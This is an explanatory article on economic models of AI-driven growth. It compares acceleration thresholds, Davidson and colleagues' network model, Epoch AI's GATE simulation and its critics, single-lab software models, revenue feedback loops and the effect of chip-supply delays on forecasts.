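These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because of chips. Epoch AI uses almost the same return to research for chips in GATE, 5.2. This is the growth in graphics chips' performance per dollar between 2006 and 2022 divided by the growth in research spending. If future chip research is only half as productive, the threshold for automating chip research alone doubles to 40%. The simple condition also leaves out physical limits, which chips may be approaching.

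Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine how soon growth will become fast. Suppose AI helps only with chip research, and chips' performance per dollar starts out growing at 27.5% a year, the rate in GATE. If AI does 25% of the research, just above the threshold, growth becomes infinite after 73 years in the equations. This takes 12 years if AI does half the research and 4.5 years if it does all of it. These times also depend on λ. With GATE's λ of only 0.14 and the same return to research, even full automation takes 32 years.

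### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the six years are the time until the model stops applying.

With 5% automation elsewhere, the terms sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.08, or about 1.33. Software's term is the largest, but at 1 it only reaches the threshold for accelerating growth, so the acceleration comes from chips and output. If software's difficulty exponent were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be almost exactly 1 and growth would barely accelerate.

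The simplified equations above give a similar date. They reach a singularity in a little over five years when software progress starts at threefold a year and growth in chip performance starts at 27.5%. But by then software has improved by more than ten orders of magnitude. GATE's default settings allow only four, which the equations pass after about three and a half years. The date therefore depends on software improvements that may be impossible.

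The condition does not include the labour share because it treats everything in an automated field as work that X can supply. But software research also needs experiments, and if better software does not reduce the compute they need, the share matters. Suppose AI does all the labour in software research, β is 1 for software, and output and better chips supply more experimental compute. For explosive growth, AI must also do about 3% of the tasks in the other sectors if labour's share s is 0.7, 6% if s is 0.34 and 7% if s is 0.12.

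These thresholds differ far less than those for fixed hardware, where a lab with s = 0.34 would need a return to research of about 3 and one with s = 0.12 would need more than 8. So when the rest of the economy can supply more compute, the labour share has much less influence on whether growth eventually explodes. It still affects how fast software improves in the first few years, before the extra chips arrive.

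### When tasks are complements

All these thresholds assume a Cobb-Douglas function. If tasks are complements, the sum of terms shrinks as AI labour grows, unless AI keeps learning new tasks.

Suppose AI accounts for 13% of a sector's labour costs, which is just enough for explosive growth if the same is true in every sector. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 (ρ = −0.65, the default in GATE). If AI labour grows tenfold and AI learns no new tasks, AI's share of labour costs falls to 3%. If AI labour grows a thousandfold, the share falls below 0.2%. The sum of terms shrinks in proportion, so the acceleration stops.

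Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the CES function, this means the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks must rise by a factor of 10^(1−σ) each time AI labour grows tenfold relative to human labour, which keeps AI's share of labour costs constant. With σ = 0.61, the factor is about 2.5. If AI can do half of all tasks today, it must be able to do 71% after the first tenfold rise, 86% after the second and 94% after the third.

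AI also has to learn at an increasing pace. If AI labour first takes a year to grow tenfold and later takes a month, AI must then learn in a month as much as it used to learn in a year. Tadepalli's model of a single lab has the same difficulty, because the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking. The difficulty is greater for the whole economy, where many of the remaining tasks are physical, and progress in software research gives little reason to expect equally rapid progress in construction or mining.

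### GATE: from investment to automation

In the network model, the modeller chooses how much work AI does in each sector. *GATE* calculates it from the amount of computing power. At each moment, the simulation goes through these steps:

1. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, new chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital, so as to give the average household the best consumption over time.
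2. Research spending raises the efficiency of chips and software. Better software helps every existing chip at once, but better chip designs help only new chips.
3. The planner splits the available effective compute between training one ever larger AI model and running AI workers.
4. More training increases the range of tasks that AI can do, and more computing power for running AI increases the number of workers on each task.
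5. AI workers, people and capital produce output, part of which the planner invests again.

The simulation starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 operations and AI doing about 10% of tasks. Epoch AI chose the 10% to match the share of world output that already goes on running computers. That is a rather indirect measure of automation, but it does give the figure a basis, contrary to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, in which the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin mock it as a number from nowhere.

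Full automation takes 10^36.5 effective operations of training, an estimate based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. AI can also do harder tasks by thinking for longer, which can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. A training run of 10^34 effective operations would therefore be enough for AI to do every task, though the hardest would be very expensive. Epoch AI says the estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and is one of the settings that affect the results most.

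The research equations have the same form as the Jones equation, but their input is money. The model has no labour share because it doesn't distinguish spending on researchers from spending on experiments. Epoch AI suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks. With the default λ of 0.14, spending ten times as much makes software progress 1.38 times as fast, and spending a thousand times as much makes it 2.6 times as fast.

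The model starts with software research spending of $5 billion a year, roughly 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. This leaves out their experimental compute. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. If true spending was already several times higher than the starting figure, the planner has less room to increase it, so software would speed up less than the model predicts.

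### What slows GATE down

The main friction in *GATE* is the cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly. In the default settings, adding as much computing power in a year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, while adding 10% costs about a third more than normal. *GATE* bases these costs partly on how long semiconductor factories take to build, which is 1.6 to 2.2 years.

This friction may be too strong when the world's AI chips grow 3.3-fold a year, as they have recently. After allowing for the 30% of chips that GATE assumes fail or become obsolete each year, the formula implies that growing this fast costs about 21 times the normal price. Chip buyers have paid high margins, but far lower than that. One explanation is that chipmakers were able to shift production from other products to AI chips. This will get harder as AI takes up more of their capacity.

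Other limits apply much later. The default settings allow chips to become at most 100,000 times more efficient per dollar and software at most 10,000 times more efficient, and research slows as it approaches these limits. Waste heat caps the world's total computation at 2 × 10^38 operations a year.

Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit output. In an Epoch AI example with ρ = −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises total output only 2.25-fold, which is enough for between four and five years of growth at 20% a year. AI would have to keep learning new tasks for that growth to continue.

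### The dates and growth rates in GATE

According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), the world economy can build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions about research. In the model, investment in computing exceeds 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when GATE came out, and economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year.

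The default run is far more aggressive than this suggests, with world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho both work on the model, but they call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. They point out that average growth this high would require output to surge in almost every industry, including those where people still do most of the work by hand.

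The date is early largely because the model's planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, and invests accordingly. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho are not sure why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest investors may be underinvesting, but also that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

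Three optional changes are meant to make the model less aggressive. The first reduces the benefit of research spending, since companies capture only part of its value. In the second, investors believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents people from moving to new jobs when AI takes over their old ones. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. In the default run, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks. With all three changes, the economy still grows at 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, and at over 30% around full automation.

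This suggests that the predicted acceleration does not depend on the particular frictions that Potlogea and Ho varied. The runs are weaker evidence about the real economy, because they all share the same basic structure. Benzell and Fradkin consider the link between computing power and automation the least justified part of that structure, yet the rest depends on it. They also object that GATE uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so hedge-trimming is as good a substitute for bus-driving as for any other job. And automating a task may add little to output. Software now transcribes their podcast, but without it they would probably have had no transcripts.

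Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not forecasts, and advises using them mainly to understand how investment, automation and growth interact. It also expects the model to perform poorly near and after full automation. The 2027 figure should therefore carry very little weight in a timeline forecast. The two-decade figure is more robust, but it assumes that enough computing power makes any task automatable, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

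### How the approaches differ

*GATE* leaves out one of the network model's main loops, in which AI speeds up research on general technology and so makes everything else more productive. In GATE, AI raises output only by adding workers, and productivity outside AI never changes. Epoch AI left this loop out partly because it often produces infinite growth, which the planner's calculation can't handle.

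GATE also has no software intelligence explosion in the usual sense. Potlogea and Ho found that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year, because research in the model depends on spending rather than AI labour. In the network model, by contrast, AI can do all the software research while doing hardly any other work.

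Models of a single lab, by contrast, usually treat hardware as fixed, or as growing at a rate that doesn't depend on AI's success. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likens the effect of better software in a lab with fixed hardware to the effect of population growth in a growth model.

| | Lab with fixed hardware | Network growth model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Chips | The share of tasks AI does in each sector | Productivity outside AI |
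| Most suitable time span | Months to about two years | Several years to decades | The years before full automation |
| Meaning of "capital" | Chips for research | Everything that output can buy, including chips | Chips and ordinary capital, counted separately |
| What limits progress | Compute for experiments, once AI does the labour | People doing the remaining tasks | People doing the remaining tasks, and the cost of adding chips quickly |
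| Effect of a thousandfold rise in research labour | About 10 times the research effort if s = 0.34 and σ = 1 | A similar first jump, which extra output and better chips then enlarge | No direct equivalent; a thousandfold rise in software research spending makes progress 2.6 times as fast |

### Revenue that buys chips

Critics of models that hold hardware fixed argue that AI companies' hardware isn't fixed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that AI labs' revenue has been tripling every year and would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if the trend continued. That could pay for training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of the report. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that AI companies are already reinvesting revenue in chips.

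With a labour share of 0.34 and a Cobb-Douglas function, tripling experimental compute raises research effort about as much as increasing labour eightfold. A forecast that leaves out extra revenue for compute may therefore be further off than one that leaves out extra AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues work out what adding revenue does to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Three loops now contribute to the total:

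- Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves software.
- More capable AI earns revenue that buys experimental compute and AI researchers.
- More capable AI earns revenue that buys training compute and data, which make the next model more capable.

The last loop needs no research progress, so if it were strong enough, capabilities would accelerate even in a lab whose software never improved. Each loop's strength is the product of several elasticities. The two loops that involve revenue depend on five elasticities that the basic calculation doesn't need, such as the percentage rise in revenue from a 1% increase in capability. Without good estimates of these five, nobody can tell how much the extra loops add.

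Revenue also helps only if AI improves at work that customers value. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at easily checked tasks, such as optimising algorithms, but not at most other work. Software progress would then speed up while economic output hardly changed, and a model of the lab alone would be the better guide.

### Chips that take years to arrive

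Critics of growth models object that money can't buy chips immediately. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software progress alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, training efficiency would increase 19- to 58-fold in the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory.

New chips also need data centres and electricity. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need gigawatts of power. *GATE* does not model the electricity supply, and acknowledges that energy or chip manufacturing could restrict computing in ways its cost formula doesn't capture. The formula makes building faster more expensive but includes no delays, so a planner willing to pay can have any number of chips immediately. This makes GATE's early dates even less believable.

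If extra output and better chip designs add to computing power only after a fixed delay of two years, the network model's simplified equations never reach infinite growth when software's β is 1. Growth still accelerates, but in any two-year period it can draw only on chips that were already on the way.

The delay matters much less for a nearer milestone. Suppose, as before, that AI does all the software research from the first day and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, with λ and β equal to 1 for software. The simplified equations give the following times for software to improve 10,000-fold:

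| Assumption about hardware | Years |
|---|---|
| No new or better chips | 8.4 |
| Chips improve 27.5% a year and spending on them grows 2% a year, with no help from AI | 4.2 |
| AI also speeds up chip research and output, with a two-year delay | 4.1 |
| AI also speeds up chip research and output, with no delay | 3.5 |
| The stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently | 2.0 |

The growth model adds feedback through chips and output, which shortens the forecast here by at most eight months, and by only about one month with a realistic delay. The ordinary growth of hardware makes a much larger difference. Stopping that growth doubles the forecast from 4.2 to 8.4 years, while keeping up the recent rate of chip purchases cuts it to two years. For milestones a few years away, getting the growth of compute right is therefore more important than modelling how AI research feeds back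 into the economy. Keeping up the recent rate of purchases depends on investors, chip factories and power supply. Most of the chips that labs will use in the next two years will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.
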